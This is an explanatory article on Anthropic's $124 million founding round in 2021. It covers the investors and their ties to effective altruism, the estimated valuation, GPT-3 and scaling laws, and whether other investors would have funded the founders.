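# Anthropic's 2021 founding round and whether its founders could have raised the money elsewhere

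## What does it mean to ask whether Anthropic would have been funded anyway?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops large AI models, including the chatbot Claude, and researches how to make such models safe. Former employees of OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, started it in early 2021. On 28 May that year, Anthropic (2021) announced its founding round of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of the investors had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, or had publicly worried about the dangers of AI. The announcement named no venture capital firm. People still disagree about whether anyone else would have funded the company.

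The sum looks small today. In October 2026 the company filed to list its shares on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total it has raised at $141 billion, more than a thousand times the founding round. Investors in its latest private round valued the company at $965 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open*, 2026), so one per cent of it is worth nearly $10 billion.

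### The departure from OpenAI

The founders' best-known work was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in May 2020. A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, which made it ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it could translate, answer questions or do simple sums after seeing only a few examples.

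Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, had led that project. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that he and "a handful" of colleagues were leaving to start something that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". By the following June, AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least nine others from OpenAI at the new company. In an interview printed in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei said his group believed more firmly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values. Three years later, in remarks reported by Business Today (2026), he spoke more bluntly of leaders whose vision he did not share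 and whom he did not trust. Others remember a contest over power and credit as well. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account that To Vima carried in 2026, Amodei kept OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, off the language-model work and felt that he got too little recognition. When the chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to stay, he said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Some people at OpenAI saw his emphasis on safety as a way to gain control of the company, according to Big Technology (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson told the same publication that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

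### How a start-up sells shares

A young company without profits usually funds its work by selling new shares in rounds. The seed round is normally the first and smallest, followed by the Series A, the Series B, and so on. These names follow custom rather than law. Anthropic called its founding round a Series A, for example, while some participants call it the seed. In most rounds, one lead investor negotiates the price and terms, which the other investors then accept.

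Suppose two founders own all 8 million shares of a company and need to raise $2 million. A lead investor agrees to pay $1 a share, and she and a few others buy 2 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares at $1 each, so its post-money valuation, the value that the share price implies for the whole company including the new cash, is $10 million. The founders still hold 8 million shares, but their stake has fallen from 100 per cent to 80 per cent. This fall is called dilution. If the lead investor had offered only 50 cents a share, the company would have had to issue 4 million new shares to raise the same $2 million. Its post-money valuation would have been $6 million, and the founders would have kept two thirds of the company instead of 80 per cent.

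Conventional venture capital firms, which invest outside clients' money in start-ups for financial return, do this kind of bargaining routinely. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who joined the founding round, told Big Technology that an investor in a company at the very start has "essentially no data" about revenue, market or product and must decide on the people. Two competent investors could have judged the same eleven people differently, with little data to settle the disagreement. This is one reason it is hard to work out afterwards what another investor would have done.

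### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Followers of effective altruism try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many give to causes such as global health, while others put great weight on people who have not yet been born. These donors think an event that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed nearly everyone, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. They therefore believe that even a small chance of such an event can justify a lot of spending. They count an AI system escaping human control among the possible causes, along with pandemics and nuclear war.

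The founders knew the effective altruism movement well. Holden Karnofsky, who founded a philanthropy that promoted it, shared a house with both Amodeis and later married Daniela, according to To Vima.

It is less obvious why a donor who fears AI should pay a company to build more of it. Big Technology describes Anthropic's early plan as building leading language models, adopting safe practices that would pressure competitors to do the same, and publishing most of what it learned. A donor who believed in this plan could regard buying shares as a way to lower the risk, but a donor who didn't would have seen Anthropic as another company competing to build AI.

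### Why the answer matters

If other investors would have put up the same money at the same time, Tallinn and his co-investors sped up AI very little and mainly changed who owned Anthropic and who had influence over it. Even so, that change matters a lot at today's valuation.

If nobody else would have funded Anthropic, its early backers share responsibility for its existence. They can then take some credit for its safety research, but they must also answer for whatever the company added to the competition between AI laboratories. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that it added a lot, because the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. This is a reporter's judgement, and it can't be tested. People who accept it and think AI is moving too fast have grounds to object to the founding round, though those who want a cautious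 company among the leaders have reason to be grateful for it.

Without funding, the founders would very likely have kept working on AI. Altman had asked Amodei to stay at OpenAI, and other laboratories might have hired the group. The backers' effect on the pace of AI is therefore the difference between what Anthropic did and what the same people would have done elsewhere. That difference is smaller than the whole of Anthropic's work and could conceivably be close to zero. Whether someone else was ready to pay directly affects how much difference a backer made, but it is much less clear that it affects his blame or credit, since he did pay and knew what he was funding.

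### Four tests

People who say that Anthropic "would have been funded anyway" may mean quite different things. Testing the claim requires considering at least the amount of money, the date, the source and the terms.

Part of the question is whether the founders would have raised about $124 million or only a fraction of it. GPT-3 had cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Big Technology. A laboratory with $124 million could consider training models on that scale and still pay its staff. With $10 million, it would still have counted as funded and could have hired people and published papers, but it could not have trained a single model of that size.

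The date matters because the founders wanted to start in 2021. A delay of three months would have made little difference to anyone outside the company, but a delay of two years might have mattered a great deal, because the group could have lost members to better-paid jobs while its competitors kept working.

The alternatives to the actual investors include conventional venture capital firms, Big Tech (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) and rich individuals with no interest in effective altruism. These would not all have led to the same company, because a venture firm wants its shares to rise in value, while a large technology company may prefer to buy the whole laboratory or hire the people in it.

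Terms cover the price of the shares, the control that comes with them and what the investor expects the company to do. The last of these mattered in 2021. According to To Vima, Amodei wrote a memo during his final weeks at OpenAI that described two types of AI company: market companies, which build and sell products, and public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of very advanced AI. He thought the best mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. In the announcement of the founding round, he similarly said that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term". An investor who offered the full $124 million in May 2021 but insisted on sales within a year would have been funding a different company. The same is true of an investor who objected to Anthropic's legal form, the public benefit corporation, which obliges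 a for-profit company to balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

Investors' control varies just as widely, including across Anthropic's own later rounds. The largest investor in 2022 got non-voting shares and no board seat, while a partner at the firm that led the 2023 round became a director.

How much each test matters depends on why one is asking. Amount and date matter most for the pace of AI, since a venture firm's dollar buys as much computing as Tallinn's. Source and terms matter more for ownership and for how Anthropic has behaved. Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. Founders can accept a lower valuation to get money sooner, and may have to wait or raise less if they won't give up control. An unqualified yes would require another investor to pass all four tests.

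### The narrow and the wide counterfactual

The question also depends on which investors are assumed to be absent. In the narrow counterfactual, only the founding round's EA-linked investors are absent, meaning those with public ties to effective altruism or to work on reducing AI risk. Everything else stays the same, including who bought shares later. In the wide counterfactual, all EA-linked money is absent, including from later rounds.

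If a venture firm had been ready in May 2021 to invest the whole $124 million on the terms that Tallinn got, Anthropic would have been funded anyway in the narrow counterfactual. The founders would have hired staff and trained models much as they did, and in April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and himself an effective altruist, would still have led the next round of $580 million. The wide counterfactual removes Bankman-Fried as well. Big Technology reported that FTX supplied $500 million of that round, so Anthropic would have had to raise most of a far larger sum elsewhere, before ChatGPT had made language models famous. Even with the venture firm's money, it might have stalled a year later.

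The narrow version is also easier to satisfy because it assumes that EA-linked donors outside the founding round would still have been available, and one of them might have funded Anthropic instead. That would show that these particular backers were replaceable, but not that Anthropic could have done without the movement's money.

### From GPT-3 to the first round led by a venture firm

- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, and soon afterwards begins to sell access to it.
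- 29 December 2020: OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei and several colleagues are leaving.
- Beginning of 2021: the group founds Anthropic.
- 28 May 2021: Anthropic announces the founding round of $124 million.
- April 2022: Anthropic, by then a team of around 40, raises $580 million in a Series B. Anthropic names Bankman-Fried as its leader and Tallinn among the other participants.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) presents it as a research preview, free to use.
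- 23 May 2023: the law firm of Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, reports in Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023) that its client has led Anthropic's new round. Google and Salesforce's venture arm are among the other investors that Anthropic lists.

Spark's round came almost two years after the founding round and less than six months after ChatGPT's release. By then Anthropic had its own chatbot to show. An investor's enthusiasm in May 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what the same investor would have paid in May 2021, when the founders could offer a research plan and their record at OpenAI.

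## Who put up the $124 million, and why?

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's founding round. The company's announcement also named James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt as investors, along with unnamed "others". Anthropic planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research". Dario Amodei said he was pleased to have "investors that support us in this mission", but he did not say what had persuaded any of them. Evidence of their reasons has to come from interviews, their earlier gifts and what they later did with their shares.

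The Financial Times headed its report on the round "Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism", which Leo and Pablo cite in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry on Anthropic. The round can't have been a record for AI laboratories in general, because Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. It was more likely a record for a narrower category, perhaps first rounds for new laboratories. If so, nobody had yet invested this much in a comparable new laboratory, which is some reason to doubt that the founders could easily have found the money elsewhere.

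### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. In March of that year he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first to warn that advanced AI might escape human control. Tallinn had been a sceptic until then, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, which draws on an interview with him. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such dangers. Fortune (2020) also lists gifts to Yudkowsky's institute and to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

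He also bought shares in companies. He was an early investor in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google acquired in 2014, and sat on its board. By the time of the Semafor interview in 2023, he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. Fortune calls him an early backer of OpenAI, while Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and met Amodei regularly but never put money in. Semafor's account is more specific and probably more accurate.

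Tallinn already knew Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute. When he heard during the pandemic that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, he got in touch immediately. Because a rich, sympathetic acquaintance came to them, the founders had less reason to search widely. The investor list therefore shows who was close at hand and willing to invest, and would look much the same whether or not a dozen strangers would have invested too.

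He still had doubts. "On the one hand, it's great to have this safety-focused thing," he told Semafor, but he also called the new company "proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the development of AI. He didn't take a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who shared his worries about AI.

### Displacing money that doesn't care

Tallinn's general reason for buying shares in companies he fears is that he wants "to displace money that doesn't care." He assumes that a capable team will start an AI company and sell a certain number of shares whether or not he invests. Any shares bought by someone who worries about AI are then unavailable to an indifferent investor. On this reasoning, the company grows no faster than it would have otherwise, but one of its owners will press for caution.

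All of this depends on whether the indifferent investor existed, because otherwise Tallinn displaced nothing. Most people will think it possible but not certain that such an investor existed. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that others would have supplied the full $124 million, and a 20 per cent chance that the founders would have raised nothing. The founding round then added, on average, 20 per cent of $124 million, or about $25 million, to what they would have had. If the chances were reversed, it added about $99 million.

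A venture firm that lost the deal to Tallinn could also have invested the same $124 million in another AI company, which would have raised total investment in AI by the full amount. But few groups in early 2021 had built anything like GPT-3, so the firm might just as well have invested outside AI, for example in a payments company.

By 2023 Tallinn was pessimistic about whether a worried owner could change anything. The Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause new work for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn still thought Anthropic far more careful than its competitors and gave it credit for holding back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety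 concerns, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems.

His disappointment is weaker evidence than it seems, because he should be compared with whoever would otherwise have owned his stake. That investor might have pushed Anthropic to release Claude early, and nobody knows how that would have gone. But relations between Anthropic and the safety movement have since got worse. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The same month, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, wrote of an "acrimonious split" between the company and the movement. Any influence the first backers bought did not keep the two together.

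Tallinn later argued in an online discussion that without him and Moskovitz, the founders would have had no more trouble setting up the company or raising a similar sum, and might even have got a better valuation. He thought venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as they had funded other companies founded by people from OpenAI. In his view, the founders simply did not want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He acknowledged that pointing to backers who shared their concerns might have helped them recruit.

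Tallinn led the round and knew the founders, so his opinion deserves more weight than an outsider's. He also has a stake in it, because it would mean his investment did not speed up AI. His statement supports the view that the founders chose their investors, but it is a judgement, made years afterwards, about what others would have done, and he named no firm that had offered the money.

In the same discussion he described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This argument is stronger than the one about influence because it holds even if the company ignores its worried shareholders. If Anthropic was going to sell the shares anyway, buying them moves the profit from a venture firm's clients to safety research. But this still assumes that other buyers existed. If they didn't, the investment would produce not only the profit but also an AI company that would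 not otherwise have existed.

Some people with similar fears would not accept that trade. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the dangers of AI, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and expected that owning shares would bias him in its favour. His refusal shows that some of the people who might have invested in Tallinn's place had strong reasons not to.

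### Dustin Moskovitz

Moskovitz helped Mark Zuckerberg launch Facebook in 2004 and later co-founded the project management software company Asana. According to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025), he and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna, have given away more than $4 billion. Most of their giving follows effective altruist ideas. Their main adviser is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, the Amodeis' former housemate. Muehlhauser, Tallinn's choice for the board, also worked there. The founders could therefore easily reach Moskovitz, as they could Tallinn.

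Moskovitz had also funded an AI laboratory before. Open Philanthropy has given more than $580 million towards research on catastrophic risks from AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That includes a $30 million grant in 2017 to OpenAI, which few people had heard of then. Nobody could expect a financial return on a grant, which suggests that Moskovitz and his advisers saw supporting a laboratory as one way to make AI safer. The purchase of Anthropic shares four years later fits that view.

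That is an inference from his giving, though, and his own words are much more general. When he and Tuna promised in 2010 to give away most of their wealth, he wrote that they would "donate and invest with both urgency and mindfulness" for a safer and healthier world. They planned to invest from the beginning, but he was not talking about AI laboratories.

Coacci adds that the couple have moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, which is to reinvest the returns. This is close to Tallinn's policy, and Tallinn has compared the two. The transfer does not prove why Moskovitz bought the shares in 2021, since a person can invest for profit and give the profit away later. But it does show one way the source of the money mattered, because if a conventional venture capital firm had bought the same shares, the gain would have gone to its partners and clients.

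### The Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave and Eric Schmidt

The Center for Emerging Risk Research was the only organisation that Anthropic named among the investors. Leo and Pablo note that it now operates as Polaris Ventures. It makes grants within the effective altruism movement, and its old name describes its interest, so it belongs with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the EA-linked investors. Anthropic did not explain where the money came from or what the centre hoped to achieve with its shares.

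McClave is harder to classify. Anthropic listed him second, after Tallinn, without saying who he was. He invested again in 2022, when Anthropic called him Jim, alongside Tallinn, the centre and several people from Sam Bankman-Fried's circle. Investing alongside them might suggest that he shared their concerns, but it is not enough to count him as EA-linked, and nothing he has said publicly about his reasons shows whether he was.

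Schmidt is the clearest exception on the list. His fortune comes from Google, which he ran for ten years, and he has explained his investment as a bet on people. He takes a serious public interest in AI and chaired a US government commission on AI and national security that reported in March 2021, but he has no particular tie to effective altruism. *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, a Reuters list of backers on KSL, mentions that he has also funded the new company of Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that AI threatens human survival. An investor who chose companies because they feared AI would be unlikely to fund both. Schmidt's investment shows that the founders could interest at least one very rich investor who did not need to share their worries.

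According to the same list, Tallinn backed Zyphra, which develops open-source AI, and Rain AI. So he did not invest only in companies founded on safety either, though his displacement argument would apply to almost any AI company that someone else was about to fund.

### Did a venture capital firm take part?

Anthropic named no venture firms, but its list of investors ended with "and others", and two databases name some. StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Anthropic raising $120M in May 2021* (2021) lists Innovation Endeavors, a venture firm that Schmidt co-founded. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, also lists it in *Anthropic stock*, along with seven other firms and start-up programmes, including Y Combinator, Boldstart Ventures and Breakthrough Energy Ventures.

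There are good reasons to doubt these entries, which would place conventional venture capital in the founding round. Forge counts "James Mcclave" and "Jim Mcclave" as two investors. Breakthrough Energy Ventures funds climate technology and would be an odd investor in a language-model laboratory. Forge also lists the Series B as $981.5 million in February 2023, whereas Anthropic announced $580 million in April 2022, so its entries may combine purchases made at different times. The databases also do not confirm each other. Both list several obscure private investors whom Anthropic never named, which suggests that their entries came from a common source.

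Innovation Endeavors is the most plausible of the eight because it is Schmidt's firm. But Anthropic named him rather than the firm, and Reuters lists him as a personal backer. Someone compiling a database could easily have credited his personal cheque to the firm.

A venture fund may have been among the "others" and invested a small amount. But buying a few shares at a price Tallinn had already agreed would show only that the fund found the price acceptable, not that it would have negotiated the round itself and put up most of the $124 million.

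### What the investors paid

Anthropic's announcement gave no valuation. The most widely cited figure, found mainly on websites that collect data about start-ups, is a post-money valuation of $550 million. At that valuation, $124 million of new shares would have made up 22.5 per cent of the company (124/550).

Forge gives a different figure and explains its source better. It records 48.6 million new shares at $2.57 each, for a total of $124.62 million, and a post-money valuation of $623 million. Forge bases its valuations on certificates of incorporation, which companies file with the state where they are registered. A certificate normally gives the issue price of each class of preferred shares, the kind investors usually buy, and the maximum number the company may issue. It need not state how many ordinary shares the founders and staff hold, so the price per share is more reliable than the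 valuation of the whole company. Forge's figures give the investors a stake of almost exactly 20 per cent. The two sides may have agreed on that stake, or Forge may have assumed it in its estimate.

Which figure is right makes little difference to whether the founders could have raised the money elsewhere. Excluding the new cash, the investors valued a company a few months old, without a product, at roughly $426 million on the first figure and $498 million on the second. To offer similar terms, another investor would have had to pay $124 million for about a fifth of the company.

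Forge puts the share price in Anthropic's May 2026 round at $589.01, about 229 times the price in 2021. Dilution had reduced the shares sold in the founding round to only about 3 per cent of the company by then, but at that price they would have been worth some $28.6 billion. That is the sum at issue when people ask who would have owned Anthropic if Tallinn and the others had stayed away.

### How much of the money was EA-linked?

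Three of the five named investors have clear ties to effective altruism or to work on AI risk. The individual amounts are not public, so it is unclear whether most of the money came from investors with such ties. Tallinn led the round, but a lead investor may buy less than half of the shares. Semafor put his start-up investments at more than $100 million in total, spread over more than 100 companies and a dozen years, so he is unlikely to have supplied most of the $124 million.

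Later reports about the stakes allow rough estimates of what investors paid. Moskovitz's stake, for example, was valued at $500 million. If he bought all of those shares in the founding round, their original cost depends on the share price used to value them. At the $30 that investors paid in March 2024, the stake would be 16.7 million shares, which would have cost him $43 million. At the September 2025 price of $140.97, it would be only 3.5 million shares, bought for $9 million. These estimates range from 7 per cent of the round to more than a third, and he may have bought some shares later or kept some back.

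More surprisingly, Schmidt, the best-known investor without ties to effective altruism, may also have been one of the largest. EconoTimes' *Eric Schmidt Joined Anthropic’s $124 Million Series A in 2021* reports that the size of his investment is undisclosed, but that Bloomberg has put his present holding at about 1 per cent of the company. Anthropic has not confirmed this estimate. Forge's price and valuation for May 2026 imply about 1.64 billion shares, so 1 per cent is 16.4 million shares. At $2.57 each they would have cost $42 million, a third of the founding round. That would make him one of the largest investors in the round if the estimate is right and he bought early, but he may well have paid less in 2021 and bought more afterwards.

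So the EA-linked share could plausibly be well under two thirds or nearly the whole, depending on how much Schmidt and McClave invested and on people whose names Anthropic never published. In the narrow counterfactual, if Schmidt put in $42 million and would have done so anyway, the founders would have had to replace at most $82 million rather than $124 million. They would also have had to replace Tallinn as lead investor, which might have been harder. Schmidt bought at a price someone else had negotiated, and he might have waited, or paid less, if nobody had gone first.

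## What did the founders have to offer an investor in early 2021?

The founders had no product to show in early 2021, so an investor had to judge them mainly on their work at OpenAI, much of which was public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists seven co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The newsletter Projects of AI lists eight: the Amodei siblings, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Ben Mann, Jack Clark and Chris Olah.

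Six of those eight co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors and lists who did what. Dario Amodei designed and led the research. He, Brown, Mann and four colleagues built the large models and the software for training them. Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and they helped decide how big to make it and how much text to use. Clark led the analysis of its social effects. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60 per cent of its computing power for the project.

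Olah was a leading researcher on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business.

### What GPT-3 could do

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen sets of questions without retraining it for any of them. They put some examples, typically between 10 and 100, before each question. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 answered 71.2 per cent correctly. The best earlier system, which had special training and could search documents, got 68.0 per cent. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0 to 86.4 per cent. The researchers also asked about 80 Americans to tell short news articles written by GPT-3 from ones written by people, and they were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

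The larger model was better at arithmetic. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right. But an investor looking for a reliable product could still find plenty to worry about. GPT-3 solved only a quarter of four-digit sums, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a short text, it scored 79.3 per cent, behind both the best specialised model (85.6) and people (95.6).

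An outsider could have learned all of this. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field published in March, described GPT-3 as the largest known model of its type and noted that it beat specially trained models on some tasks but not all.

### Why scaling laws looked like a forecast

The founders' work on scaling laws may have been worth more to an investor than GPT-3, because it concerned models nobody had built yet. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it.

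This error is called the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction therefore has a loss near zero. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the computing power. For a model with *N* parameters and enough text, they found approximately

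L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of the number of parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5 per cent (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95). The network's shape, such as whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide, made little difference. Four of the paper's ten authors, including Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the research, went on to found Anthropic.

GPT-3 tested the idea with more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in that study. Brown and colleagues found the trend continued over a further hundredfold increase in computing power, with at most a slight departure. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues then found the same pattern in models of images, video and mathematical problems (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, 2020). Five of the founders co-wrote that paper.

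Most research can fail after the money has gone. Here a team could train small models cheaply, fit the curve and estimate how well a far more expensive one would do. Henighan and colleagues give this formula for language models:

L(C) = (C / 3.47 × 10⁸)^−0.048

*C* is the computing power used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. A training run of 3,000 units, roughly the scale of GPT-3's, gives a loss of about 1.75, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of 17 per cent for the correct token. The founders could have predicted for an investor, before spending any money, that ten times the computing power would reduce the loss to 1.57 and raise the probability to 21 per cent.

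The founders could not have said what the 21 per cent improvement would be worth, because there was no formula for predicting whether it would lead to a product that a law firm or a hospital would buy. The sudden jump in arithmetic ability suggested that particular skills were much harder to predict than the average loss. An investor had to believe that models would keep gaining useful abilities as the loss fell.

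The founders believed that language models would keep improving smoothly as they grew. "We could see the path to the models getting good," Clark told Big Technology. Amodei had held this view for years, having seen speech recognition improve in the same way at the Chinese search company Baidu, which he joined in 2014. Some outsiders agreed. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, reports that several expected the trend to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. To an investor who shared this belief, much of the technical risk in Anthropic's plan was already gone, and the rest looked more like engineering.

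### What stayed at OpenAI

The founders could not take GPT-3 with them. OpenAI owned the code and the weights, which are the learned values of the model's parameters, and it kept the customers who had begun to pay for access. Microsoft supplied the computers. Anthropic would have to rent machines, write new software and train a model from scratch.

The new company could start from a published method for training a large language model. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, lists the number of layers in the network, the mixture of texts and most of the training settings. This made the founders' job easier, but Google's researchers could read the same paper. The founders' advantage over them was knowing what papers usually leave out, such as which approaches had failed and how to keep a very large training run going.

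Alec Radford and Scott Gray, who also had some of that knowledge, stayed at OpenAI and were not among Anthropic's founders. The GPT-3 paper credits Radford with first showing that language models could learn from a few examples, and Gray with the fast low-level code that ran on the chips.

The paper also reports that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so the team estimated the effect of the error instead. If OpenAI could not justify the cost of a second run, a start-up with $124 million had little room for a serious mistake.

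The founders also had no commercial plan. "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money," Amodei told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, adding that he had never run a company and knew nothing about business. His account fits what Anthropic announced in May 2021, a programme of research and "prototypes" with no product and no customers, though a successful chief executive may enjoy telling the story this way.

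### A tenth of the cost

According to Big Technology, Amodei told prospective investors that Anthropic had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the cost. If that was true, $124 million would go as far as $1.24 billion spent by a competitor, which is more than Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. But Big Technology does not date the pitch and connects it with the billions that Anthropic later raised from Amazon and Google, so Amodei may not have put it this way in early 2021.

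An investor in early 2021 would have had some reason to take the founders' pitch seriously. Kaplan and colleagues had worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more text. By their estimate, a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much text. They thought most researchers were wasting computing power by training small models for too long.

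But OpenAI had these results too, and had published them. A tenfold advantage over OpenAI would have had to come from somewhere else, perhaps better software or fewer failed runs. It was unlikely to come from a better network shape, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape hardly mattered. In early 2021 the claim rested on confidence in the team, and investors could not check it until the team had trained a large model.

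### Schmidt's bet on the people

Eric Schmidt was the closest to an ordinary technology investor among those Anthropic named. He told Big Technology that he knew Amodei's then girlfriend, now his wife, socially and met Amodei through her. They talked about technology while Amodei was at OpenAI and about business once he had started Anthropic. Schmidt had "essentially no data", so he relied on his view of Amodei as "a brilliant scientist" who would hire others like him, and expected "a very interesting research lab".

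There was a great deal of data about the technology, as the scaling laws show, but Schmidt lacked the information that investors normally use to value a business. He was well placed to do without it because he had run Google and had talked to Amodei before there was a company to invest in. A partner at a venture firm might have had only a few meetings and a stack of papers to judge by.

Schmidt could also afford to own part of an interesting laboratory for its own sake, whereas a venture firm has to explain to its clients how it expects to make money. His investment is good evidence that the founders could persuade a rich technologist who knew them, but much weaker evidence that they could have persuaded venture firms. He also gave this account in 2025, after the investment had paid off.

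### How large Anthropic had to become

Venture firms expect to lose money on many of their investments, so they look for a few that can return many times what they paid. Tenfold is a reasonable target for a company at such an early stage. At the commonly cited post-money valuation of $550 million, Anthropic would have to be worth $5.5 billion to return tenfold without further dilution. But it would need to raise more money for larger models, and if later rounds halved the investor's stake, it would have to be worth $11 billion.

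| Value of the whole company at sale | Return with the original stake | Return if later rounds halve the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $650 million | 1.2 times | 0.6 times |
| $5.5 billion | 10 times | 5 times |
| $11 billion | 20 times | 10 times |
| $100 billion | 182 times | 91 times |

Nobody had sold an AI research company for anything close to $11 billion. Press reports put the price of the best-known sale, DeepMind's to Google in 2014, at between about $400 million and $650 million. Even at the highest of these prices, an investor who bought at Anthropic's valuation would have barely broken even before dilution and lost money after it. In late 2020, the software company ServiceNow bought Element AI, a Montreal company co-founded by the prominent researcher Yoshua Bengio, for a reported $230 million, less than its investors had put in.

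Some companies with established products did sell for much more. Microsoft agreed in April 2021 to pay $19.7 billion for Nuance, which sold speech-recognition software to hospitals and had annual sales of more than $1 billion. To be worth $11 billion, Anthropic would probably have to become a company of that sort. If buyers valued it at ten times its annual sales, for example, it would need sales of $1.1 billion.

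### The case for investing

An investor might have set these precedents aside because no earlier laboratory had been able to forecast its own progress. If the scaling laws held, language models would improve for years, and a company that sold the best ones might be worth far more than DeepMind was in 2014. Suppose an investor thought Anthropic had a 5 per cent chance of reaching $100 billion, roughly Facebook's value when it went public in 2012, and would otherwise be worth nothing. Even with the stake halved, success would return 91 times the investment, so the expected return would be about 4.5 times the investment. The investor would break even on average if the chance of success were only 1.1 per cent.

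OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, so the founders didn't have to invent a way of making money. Brown and colleagues estimated that producing 100 pages of text with GPT-3 used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity. Chips and staff cost much more, but software investors are used to products that are expensive to develop and cheap to supply.

Investors who wanted to own part of a serious competitor to OpenAI in early 2021 also had few other teams to choose from. If Anthropic failed, a large technology company might still pay well for its staff. The founders needed only one firm with enough money to take the scaling laws seriously and agree to lead the round, even if almost every other investor thought the laws were a curiosity.

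### The case for staying out

The same scaling laws gave an investor a reason to prefer Google. If performance depended on size and hardly at all on design, the advantage went to whoever could buy the most computers, and a start-up would have to keep raising money to keep up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these formulas also show diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent for computing power at 0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. A start-up would have to sell new shares to pay for it, and if later rounds cut the first investors' stake to a quarter of its original size rather than a half, a tenfold return would require a company worth $22 billion.

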